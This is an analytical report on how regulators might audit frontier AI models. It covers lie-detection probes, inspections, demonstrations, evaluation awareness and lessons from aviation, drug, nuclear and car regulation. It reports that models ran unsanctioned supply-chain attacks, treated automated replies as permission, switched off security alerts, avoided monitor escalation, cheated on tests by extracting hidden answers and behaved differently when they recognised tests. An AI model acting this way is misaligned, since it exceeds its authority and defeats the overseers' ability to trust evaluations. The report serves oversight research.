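The swapped answers are the reverse case. The researchers chose each substitute so that it changed the classifier's verdict but looked plausible. An auditor that saw only the verdicts did no better than chance, regardless of how many queries it made or how large its probe was. The hidden layers helped because they still carry traces of the input the model actually processed, and a developer would find it harder to fake several layers consistently than to change one answer. Still, an average of about 0.7 is far from reliable detection, and a company could probably contest any single finding based on it.

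For the lies, the researchers used models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to say whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model gave the right one without those instructions. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts with no access to the model's internals scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and the layer they scored 0.98. More data therefore made up for much of the missing access, but not quite all of it. The benefit of access also varied by model. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model, and full access raised those scores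 by 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A law that fixed the level of access after a trial on Gemma would require too little access to Mistral's model.

Even a score of 0.98 is less impressive when lies are rare. A probe with that score might catch 90 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, 100,000 replies contain 100 lies. The probe would catch about 90 of them but also flag about 5,000 honest replies, so someone would have to check more than 50 flagged replies for each lie found.

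The bigger problem is that the probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lie absent from their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probes did no better than guessing on two of the models. A regulator checking whether a model hides its abilities would be looking for an unfamiliar kind of lie, because nobody has a labelled collection of real cases to train a probe on.

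These results come from toy classifiers with five inputs each, language models well below the frontier, and benchmark data. The researchers gave their simulated auditors access to activations but not to weights or training data, both of which they list as next steps. The experiment therefore can't show what an auditor could do by retraining a model or reading its training data.

### A hidden objective

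In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had teams investigate a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, investigators who had the weights and training data uncovered the objective, but the team limited to API access did not.

This is probably the most direct evidence that deep access can reveal something that queries miss, and it concerns the kind of thing regulators would most like to know. But it comes from one game with one model and a handful of teams, so some of the difference could be due to skill or luck. The teams that succeeded had both weights and training data, so it is hard to say which a regulator should insist on. The choice matters because training data raises copyright and privacy questions that weights don't. And because the model was deliberately given a hidden objective, the game can't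 show how often investigators would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

### What outsiders found with the safeguards off

The evidence on closed frontier models comes from outsiders without white-box access. The best example is UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra. AISI had the model before its public release, with the cyber classifiers switched off, and ran it in a simulation where the instructions put some systems off limits.

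Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI made the limits in the instructions more explicit, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks. It often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester who saw only its actions, and not its reasoning, might have concluded that Astra had misunderstood the reply.

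OpenAI's own test had ranked the models in the opposite order. It recorded scope violations in 0 per cent of cases for Astra and 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, written for the security company Socket. The two tests put the models in different situations, which can change how often they exceed their scope. OpenAI acknowledged this six days after the launch, when it added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

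The percentages for Astra and Sol would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the gap between the two is too large to be explained by chance. But by the 3/n rule, zero cases in 48 runs for GPT-5.5 would be compatible with a true rate of about 6 per cent, similar to Sol's.

AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are also designed to block this behaviour, so the result describes the underlying model rather than the product customers use.

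The institute learned something similar by accident in July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks. It tested seven models on them in 122 runs, with the classifiers off and internet access on. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, and says the incident involved real people and organisations. The evaluators discovered this because they had access to the models and the transcripts, and neither a system card nor a developer's summary would have contained it.

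The deciding factor was that someone other than the developer had chosen the test. None of this required examining activations or weights.

### What records and interviews added

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has gone furthest in examining what developers keep to themselves. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. Its first review, in 2025, covered a report on sabotage, the danger that a model would secretly work against the company. For that review, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

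The following year METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied the unredacted text, a draft of its own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026). METR found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly but had problems with the strength of its reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was over how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was, which matters because an insensitive assessment can miss a fault in the model.

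A further review, in May 2026, was harsher. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. This was a judgment of the argument and doesn't mean that the risk is high.

It is hard to tell how much the access contributed. A careful reader of the public report could have noticed a gap in the reasoning, but could not have asked Anthropic two dozen follow-up questions or checked whether the missing passages filled the gap. METR could do both. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that METR had seen a version of the sabotage report with five passages that Anthropic cut before publication. So Anthropic could not answer METR's objection by saying that the support was in those passages.

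For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information on how they used and monitored AI agents internally. METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

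Outsiders can learn little from system cards about how closely a company monitors the agents its own engineers use. METR could assess this only because four companies answered the same questions about the same month. But the companies could remove private details from what METR published, so readers have to take part of its reasoning on trust.

The clearest case of internal records changing outsiders' understanding came in November 2026. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate ranged from roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

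Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models are consistent with Mythos being a one-off jump and the pace otherwise staying the same. The scores of the unreleased models rule out that explanation. No amount of testing public models would have done so, because the evidence was in models that the public could not use.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had redacted a lot and accepted that this made METR's conclusions harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He explained that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A regulator with its own right to the data would not have had to rely on the published version.

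Records also have limits. Goyal and colleagues note that in the Hugging Face investigation, METR's researchers could not query the main model involved. The researchers could work out what the agents had done in July but could not rerun the model to see how often it would do the same.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an imagined case to show why an investigator wants both the records of the firm using a model and the developer's access to the model itself. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and prompts, so it can look for a planted instruction or a corrupted database entry, but it can't see inside the model. The model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator with only the assistant's outputs has to build a stand-in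 model and guess at the cause, with much less confidence.

The paper reports no experiments, but it rightly warns that an inspector who arrives months after an incident, even with full legal powers, may find that the best evidence no longer exists. Activations and the exact text the model was working from exist only briefly, and companies rarely save them. A developer may also update a model without telling anyone, and outsiders then cannot reproduce what happened.

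### Where deeper access added little

A test that a model passes settles more than one that it fails. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A regulator who wants to know whether these models can take over a similar network has the answer, and reading their activations would not change it. A flaw in the test would, and this test had one. A setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, although without any login credentials.

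GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Deeper access might have been useful there, because a tester who could fine-tune the model might have learned whether it lacked the ability or only needed some training to show it. But there are cheaper things to try first. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing power an agent may use changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, so a regulator with a fixed budget might learn more from longer runs than from a dispute with the developer over access to internals.

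The evidence on lie detection is similar. On three of the four language models that Goyal and colleagues audited, access to hidden layers beyond the first added almost nothing. More access made the probes slightly worse at detecting some unfamiliar lies, presumably because they fit the training lies more closely. The paper also cites a benchmark by Parrack and colleagues (2026) in which lie detectors with white-box access only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

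Some failures are in the safeguards around a model rather than in the model itself. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate the replies. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

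An inspector who reviewed how contractors' traffic was handled might have noticed this. White-box access to the model would not have revealed it, nor would a test of the public product, where the classifiers were working. The public learned of it from Anthropic's own risk report.

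## What a demonstration proves, and how it can mislead

A regulator that has no access to a model can still ask the developer to show it working. A demonstration takes less time and expertise than an audit, the model stays on the developer's machines, and officials see the result for themselves. How much they learn depends on what they want to check.

A demonstration can prove that a system is able to do something, even if the system later fails to do it. It can't prove that the system never misbehaves, because a model that behaves well in a hundred sessions may still misbehave in the next. But a single harmful answer can disprove a claim that the safeguards always work.

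A demonstration is best at proving that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that a model is safe. This is awkward for a regulator because developers would much rather demonstrate safety than danger.

### Filters and shutdowns

If a developer claims that its filter blocks 500 listed requests for help with weapons, officials can test the claim by sending all 500. If the filter blocks every one, the claim is true of that filter on that day.

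The claim that the filter blocks requests like these is much broader. OpenAI's figures for a related protection illustrate the difference. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks in a test of indirect prompt injection, in which a document or web page that the model reads contains hidden malicious instructions. If attempts are independent, an official who tried ten such attacks would have about a 98 per cent chance of seeing no failure, while an attacker who made 1,000 would have about an 88 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

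OpenAI handles this problem in another test by fixing the number of attempts in advance. Each attempt is a conversation of several turns meant to talk the model out of its refusals, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. A regulator could ask a developer to show that a particular team can't get unsafe help in 1,000 attempts, a claim narrow enough to check.

A demonstration is also a good way to test a shutdown. Officials could pick a job running inside OpenAI, ask the company to stop it and time the response. They would learn whether the shutdown switch works and whether somebody is on duty.

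Officials would learn less from a shutdown drill if a person raised the alarm, because the drill would not test whether OpenAI's automatic monitor can detect a problem. The monitor ranks the problems it detects, and only the highest rank pages the security team. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in an isolated copy of its services, the model sometimes avoided that rank. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, in a separate incident, an agent inside OpenAI switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's order not to send Slack messages as applying to the alerts too. A shutdown drill the day before might have shown no problem. Officials would do better to start the drill with planted misbehaviour, at a time they choose.

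No demonstration could prove that a model is safe, because that claim covers every request, tool and user, including tools that do not exist yet. A regulator could ask the developer which narrower claims its confidence is based on, and then ask for demonstrations of those.

Lawmakers have shown little interest in live demonstrations of AI, although aviation regulators have long used them to test aircraft evacuations. *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026) describes measures in the European Union, Australia and the United States that involve evaluations, access and incident reports, but mentions no demonstrations for officials. Australia's proposed AI Standards legislation, for example, would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and report incidents quickly to the government. The American bills for mandatory review don't appear to require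 a demonstration either. One reason may be that regulators who can run a model themselves have little need to watch the developer run it.

### When the developer picks the tasks

A developer can mislead officials without faking anything, because small changes to a task can greatly affect the result. In UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out the internet more explicitly.

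An official who watched ten runs of the stricter version would have about a 96 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, compared with about 28 per cent for the looser version. Many real users write loose instructions, so a developer that demonstrated only the stricter version would make the model look better than it is in real use.

The developer may also choose a poor test in good faith. OpenAI says that after the Hugging Face attack it built the test in which Astra never left its authorised scope, so it was testing for a danger it already knew about. The company later revised the system card to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. The timing matters because a model may do well in situations that resemble its training and badly in others.

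Tasks from real use are harder to arrange in the developer's favour. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and let Astra take the last turn in each. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol on that kind of work. But Astra's rate was about one task in 1,600, so officials who watched for an afternoon would almost certainly see no cases.

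### When the version on show is not the version on sale

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with public weights. On LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, Maverick ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Meta's announcement mentioned this, but the software developer Simon Willison admitted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he had missed it.

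LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, which suggested that Meta had tuned it to win votes. The version that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

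heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the model "experimental" and that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. LMArena replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it updated its policies (Willison, 2025). A regulator that asked to see "Llama 4 Maverick" without defining the term could have had the same dispute with Meta.

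Most differences between versions have a more innocent cause, which is that outsiders who test before release often have to work on an unfinished model. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra for three days. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model that became Claude Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one.

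Testing a stronger early version does little harm if the question is whether the model is dangerous, because the error is on the side of caution. The early version is a worse guide to refusals and obedience, which developers may still be adjusting. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI changed how readily GPT-6.2 refuses high-risk requests after finding that its resistance to jailbreaks had worsened. The change was sensible, but it meant that earlier results on refusals no longer described the model.

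### When the model recognises the test

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests because engineers had written it to. AI models can recognise a test without anyone intending it, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for an experimental model. Rates in 2026 are mostly higher. Apollo's figures for Astra come from the system card, those for six OpenAI models from a November study that Infobae describes, and Anthropic's from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

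| Models and setting | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Apollo's tests | Reasoning that mentions a test | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests | Reasoning that mentions a test | 41.1%, and 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |
| Six OpenAI models, a test of whether they respect warnings | Reasoning that mentions a test | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models, similar cases in real use | Reasoning that mentions a test | 4.6% to 23.5% |
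| Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audits | Internal signals that link awareness of a test to a choice the model made | 32%, 35%, 36% and 43% |

Anthropic's figures are not comparable with the others because its investigators use tools that read the model's internals. Counts based on a model's written reasoning can miss awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that this awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when someone is evaluating them.

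Testers have already limited their conclusions because models were aware of being tested. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, given its awareness and the short testing period. A developer could easily present the same result as proof of a much more honest model. According to a post by Igor Ivanov, Apollo had also been unable to assess Claude Opus 4.6 properly, partly because it too was aware of being tested.

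None of this shows how much awareness changes a model's behaviour. The blogger cheema complains that Anthropic's latest system card gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Some evidence comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by a researcher who posts as peralice. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs on a single task, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt said that it was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The author calls this result very tentative.

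Anthropic tried something similar on Opus 4.6 by suppressing the model's internal signals of awareness that it was being tested. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offered a less worrying explanation, that considering whether a request is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse.

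In the OpenAI study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, which is the opposite of what most people fear. The model's belief about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. The models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent of those in which they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers cautioned that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI accepts that awareness of being tested can make misbehaviour look either rarer or more common than it is.

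A regulator therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that the model is always a bit worse than it looks. A developer also can't safely dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought it was in a simulation. UK AISI reports that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

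Test awareness weakens a demonstration of ability much less. A model that recognises a test may hold back, but if it takes over a network during the test, it is able to do so, unless it cheated.

### One model, three scores

METR had that problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human would need. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

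METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
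|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

If a law required extra safeguards for models that scored above 50 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring rule but covered if cheating counted as success.

There is a reasonable case for each rule. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model can do by permitted means, but it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success makes some sense for a regulator worried about attackers, who don't care about rules, but finding a test's hidden answers is a different skill from doing days of work. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids treating them as either, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

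METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the independent tester had to rely partly on the developer's own results to answer the most important question.

METR took some comfort from the cheating, because a model that misbehaves openly shows that OpenAI's monitoring can catch misbehaviour. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It says testers can't rule that out in an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to internal systems. On that view, a flawless demonstration should not reassure officials too much.

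### What would make a demonstration informative

A regulator could deal with many of these problems by controlling the conditions of the demonstration, though each condition has a cost.

The regulator should set the tasks itself and not announce them. Writing good tasks takes skilled staff, and the tasks go out of date quickly. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt, according to Engadget. The regulator also has to keep the tasks secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need privacy as well as developers, partly to protect their unpublished tests. If a task runs on the developer's machines and the developer logs it, the regulator may not be able to use it again.

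The developer should also commit to one version of the model and let the regulator verify it. The developer could compute a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any of the weights change, at the demonstration and again at release. This takes almost no effort, but the developer then can't improve the model in between without invalidating the result. The hash also doesn't cover the standing instructions, the filters or the amount of reasoning the model may do, so the regulator would have to record those separately. Making sure that customers get the same model requires inspecting the servers.

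Repeated runs are fairly cheap by comparison. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost of $168 per attempt at Zero Energy, 60 runs would cost about $10,000. If a behaviour never appeared in them, it probably occurs in fewer than about one run in twenty. Reviewing the runs would be the greater burden, because at 15 hours each they would produce 900 hours of activity, and someone would have to go through the logs. A demonstration on this scale would amount to an ordinary evaluation with officials present.

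Agreeing on the scoring rule beforehand takes time, but it stops either side from choosing the rule that gives the answer it wants. The agreed rule can still give a wrong answer. METR already had a usual rule when it tested Sol, and still did not trust the result. The regulator could ask for scores under several rules, as METR published, and say in advance which rule it will use for which decision.

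The most expensive condition is probably a new test after each significant change. AISI has suggested retesting after major model updates, new tools such as web search, or fine-tuning for a particular field, and when advances made by others let users get more out of a model. OpenAI published safety information for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, for GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, and for always-on agents built with Astra a week later. It issued another card for updated versions of Sol and Luna on 7 October (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026) and one for GPT-6.2 on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

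If each of these five needed the 20 working days that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum, the tests would take 100 working days, but the period had about 54. A regulator with enough staff could run some tests in parallel. For minor updates, it could repeat only the checks that take little work, such as the list of blocked requests and the shutdown drill, and use its unseen tasks only for new models and new tools.

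## Inspection and demonstration in other industries

Aircraft makers, drug companies and carmakers also change their products after approval, and their regulators have had decades to work out what to check. Anthropic modelled its June 2026 proposal on American aviation rules, but opponents of pre-release checks can point out that regulators also approved Volkswagen's cheating diesels and the Boeing 737 MAX.

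### Emptying an airliner

The Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer of an airliner with more than 44 seats to show, normally in a live demonstration, that a full load of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds. *Appendix J to Part 25* makes the test hard to prepare for. The cabin is dark except for the emergency lighting, and bags and blankets lie in the aisles. Only one exit from each pair works, and nobody on board may know which until the start. The manufacturer may not rehearse the test, and nobody may take part who has been in a similar one in the previous six months. At least 35 per cent of the passengers must be over 50.

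After a failed evacuation test, the manufacturer should find the cause, correct it and tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before trying again with different people, according to the FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012). If 420 of 440 passengers get out in time, the FAA may approve the aircraft for up to 420. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model that did badly in testing, but for fewer users or with fewer tools.

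Aircraft manufacturers pay for evacuation demonstrations, which in the early 1990s could cost more than $2 million for a wide-body aircraft, according to *Evacuation Demonstrations for Certification*, a chapter of a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In 12 demonstrations between 1981 and 1991, 212 of 3,761 participants were injured. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to run the test only once, but a single trial does not show how much the results would vary. AI tests can be repeated without injuring anyone.

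Because of the injuries, the FAA has accepted a combination of analysis and smaller tests since 1978. *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (Transportation Department Office of Inspector General, 2020) found that manufacturers ran two full demonstrations between 2010 and 2017 and relied on analysis nine times. In 2018 the FAA certified an aircraft based partly on a demonstration from 1974. In another case, a manufacturer used 12-year-old data to show that passengers could get through one door in time, although newer data, about three years old, indicated that they could not.

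Real evacuations usually take longer than the 90 seconds allowed in the test. In the five accidents for which the auditors could give times, evacuation took between 1 minute 48 seconds and 5 minutes. In 2024, passengers and crew needed 11 to 18 minutes to leave a Japan Airlines aircraft that had hit a coast guard plane in Tokyo, according to CBS News' *Sens. Duckworth, Baldwin call on FAA to study impact*. The FAA told the auditors that the limit is a benchmark under fixed conditions and does not predict how long evacuation will take in a given accident. That is a fair defence of using the test to compare aircraft, but a weaker one if people take the test as a promise about their own flight.

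There is some evidence that the whole system works. The FAA (2022) concluded from a committee's review of more than 290 evacuations over ten years that the large majority had succeeded. But the demonstration may have contributed little to this, since airliners now also have better lighting and seats that burn less easily. These effects are hard to separate because the FAA had no system for collecting data on evacuations that didn't count as accidents. An AI regulator could avoid this mistake by recording from the start how its test results compare with what models do after release.

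### Inspecting a drug factory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) largely trusted the data that drug companies sent it until a scandal over generic medicines in the late 1980s. It now inspects factories before approving some medicines. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, inspectors check whether the factory is ready for commercial production and works as the application describes, whether the data are genuine, and whether the company is committed to quality.

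The data check is the most useful part for AI. FDA slides describe these inspections as product-specific, with more emphasis on whether data are authentic than in inspections of medicines already on sale. An inspector can compare a figure in the application with the laboratory records behind it. For AI, an inspector could pick a score from a system card and ask for the transcripts, the settings and any runs the developer left out. This takes much less skill than building a new test and doesn't require access to the weights.

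The FDA inspects only some factories before approving a medicine. According to an archived agency page, *Inspection Acceptable?*, it generally inspected for new chemical substances, a company's first approval, and companies with a history of manufacturing problems. The FDA's *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), in force since August, strengthens this risk-based approach. Companies pay for much of the work through fees, which exceed $4 million for a new medicine with clinical data. The standard review takes about a year, including a two-month initial check. If the FDA misses its target date, the medicine stays off the market, whereas a model could be released under Gottheimer's bill.

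Inspectors can also miss fraud. McDowall, writing in a trade journal, recounts that the FDA carried out seven preapproval inspections at Able Laboratories, an American generic drug maker, without finding any falsified data. In 2005 a whistle-blower in the company's quality-control laboratory told the agency that data had been falsified. Seven visits would probably count as heavy scrutiny for an AI developer. The case doesn't show how many other companies the inspections deterred from fraud, but it suggests that a regulator needs protected informants as well as inspectors.

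*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was an early attempt to apply the FDA's approach to foundation models, its term for the general-purpose AI models that other products build on. It proposed that developers bear the burden of proving safety and that regulators examine the evidence directly throughout a model's life. This continuing review goes beyond a single approval at launch and suits products that change often.

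The FDA also requires evidence that a medicine works for a stated disease in a stated group of patients, a test that is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The agency accepts more risk when the benefit is greater, so a cancer drug can have side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. Nobody can weigh Astra's benefits in this way, because its users include hospitals, programmers and schoolchildren. The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, concluded that the FDA's approach applies most directly to a finished application with a particular use, and might be unworkable for the underlying model.

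### Loading fuel into a reactor

For some nuclear plants, the United States sets the acceptance criteria before construction. The licence lists the required inspections, tests and analyses and the result each must produce, and the owner can't load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that the plant meets every criterion.

The owner of a nuclear plant does the work and reports each item to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose inspectors check a sample. Some of these inspectors work permanently at the site, much as bank examiners do at large banks. The owner pays for this oversight because the law requires the NRC to recover nearly all its costs through fees.

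Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first reactor to complete this process, and had to meet 398 criteria. The NRC granted the licence in February 2012 and allowed fuel loading in August 2022, though most of that decade was spent on construction. In 2021, NRC inspectors found that workers had not properly separated electrical cables for safety equipment, and that the company had failed to find and fix the problem itself. This is decent evidence that inspection during construction catches problems, but one completed plant is little evidence of whether the criteria prevent accidents.

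An AI regulator could likewise agree on criteria in advance for narrow claims, such as that a developer can shut down a risky job within a set time. A criterion for loss of human control would be much harder to write because there is no accepted way to measure it. Reactor engineers also know in advance which pumps and valves keep the core cool, while AI developers have no comparable list of the parts that make a model safe.

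### Volkswagen's diesels

In Europe, a carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. It submits documents and a sample vehicle, pays a testing body, and gets a certificate that covers every car built to the same design. In the United States, carmakers do most of their own emissions testing and apply to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a certificate each model year. At the time of the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the emissions test in both places was run on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published speed pattern. The European test lasted about 20 minutes.

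Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The car ran its full pollution controls during a test and cut them back on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, uncovered the problem without looking for fraud. It hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars in ordinary driving. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them around California, and one to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory.

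In May 2014 the university published the results of its independent road test, which had found the discrepancy. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but they still failed when California's regulator tested them again. According to the EPA's notice of violation, the company admitted the cheating only after regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels. Volkswagen might have disputed the findings for longer if regulators could have inspected its cars but not blocked new models.

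AI regulators can copy the road test by testing models on tasks that look like ordinary use, as OpenAI did when it replayed old coding tasks. Moritz Contag and colleagues found the cheating routine in 2017 by analysing the engine software. Regulators can't copy that method, because a model that recognises tests has no such routine for an inspector to read.

Europe has since changed its rules. New models must also pass a test on public roads, national authorities must check some cars already on sale, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car.

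### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA lets approved employees of a manufacturer do much of the certification work on the agency's behalf. The manufacturer pays them, and the FAA decides which questions to handle itself. The FAA delegates this work because it could never hire enough engineers to check every part, and an AI regulator would have the same problem.

The 737 MAX completed certification in March 2017, after about five years. It had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but the software still relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing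 346 people in total.

An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA did not know enough about Boeing's MCAS software to judge the company's work on it independently. According to the House transportation committee's final report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, while official guidance assumed four. The pilot called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA.

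So Boeing had run the right test and got the right result. An FAA inspector with a routine right to read all of Boeing's simulator results might have found that result, but only if the inspector knew that MCAS mattered. The more general fault was that a late design change didn't trigger a new review of the safety analysis. An outside test of an unfinished AI model can likewise become outdated if the model changes afterwards.

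The FAA grounded the aircraft for about 20 months. A law passed in December 2020 kept the delegation system but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about such software, and gave the FAA more control over which of their employees could act on its behalf.

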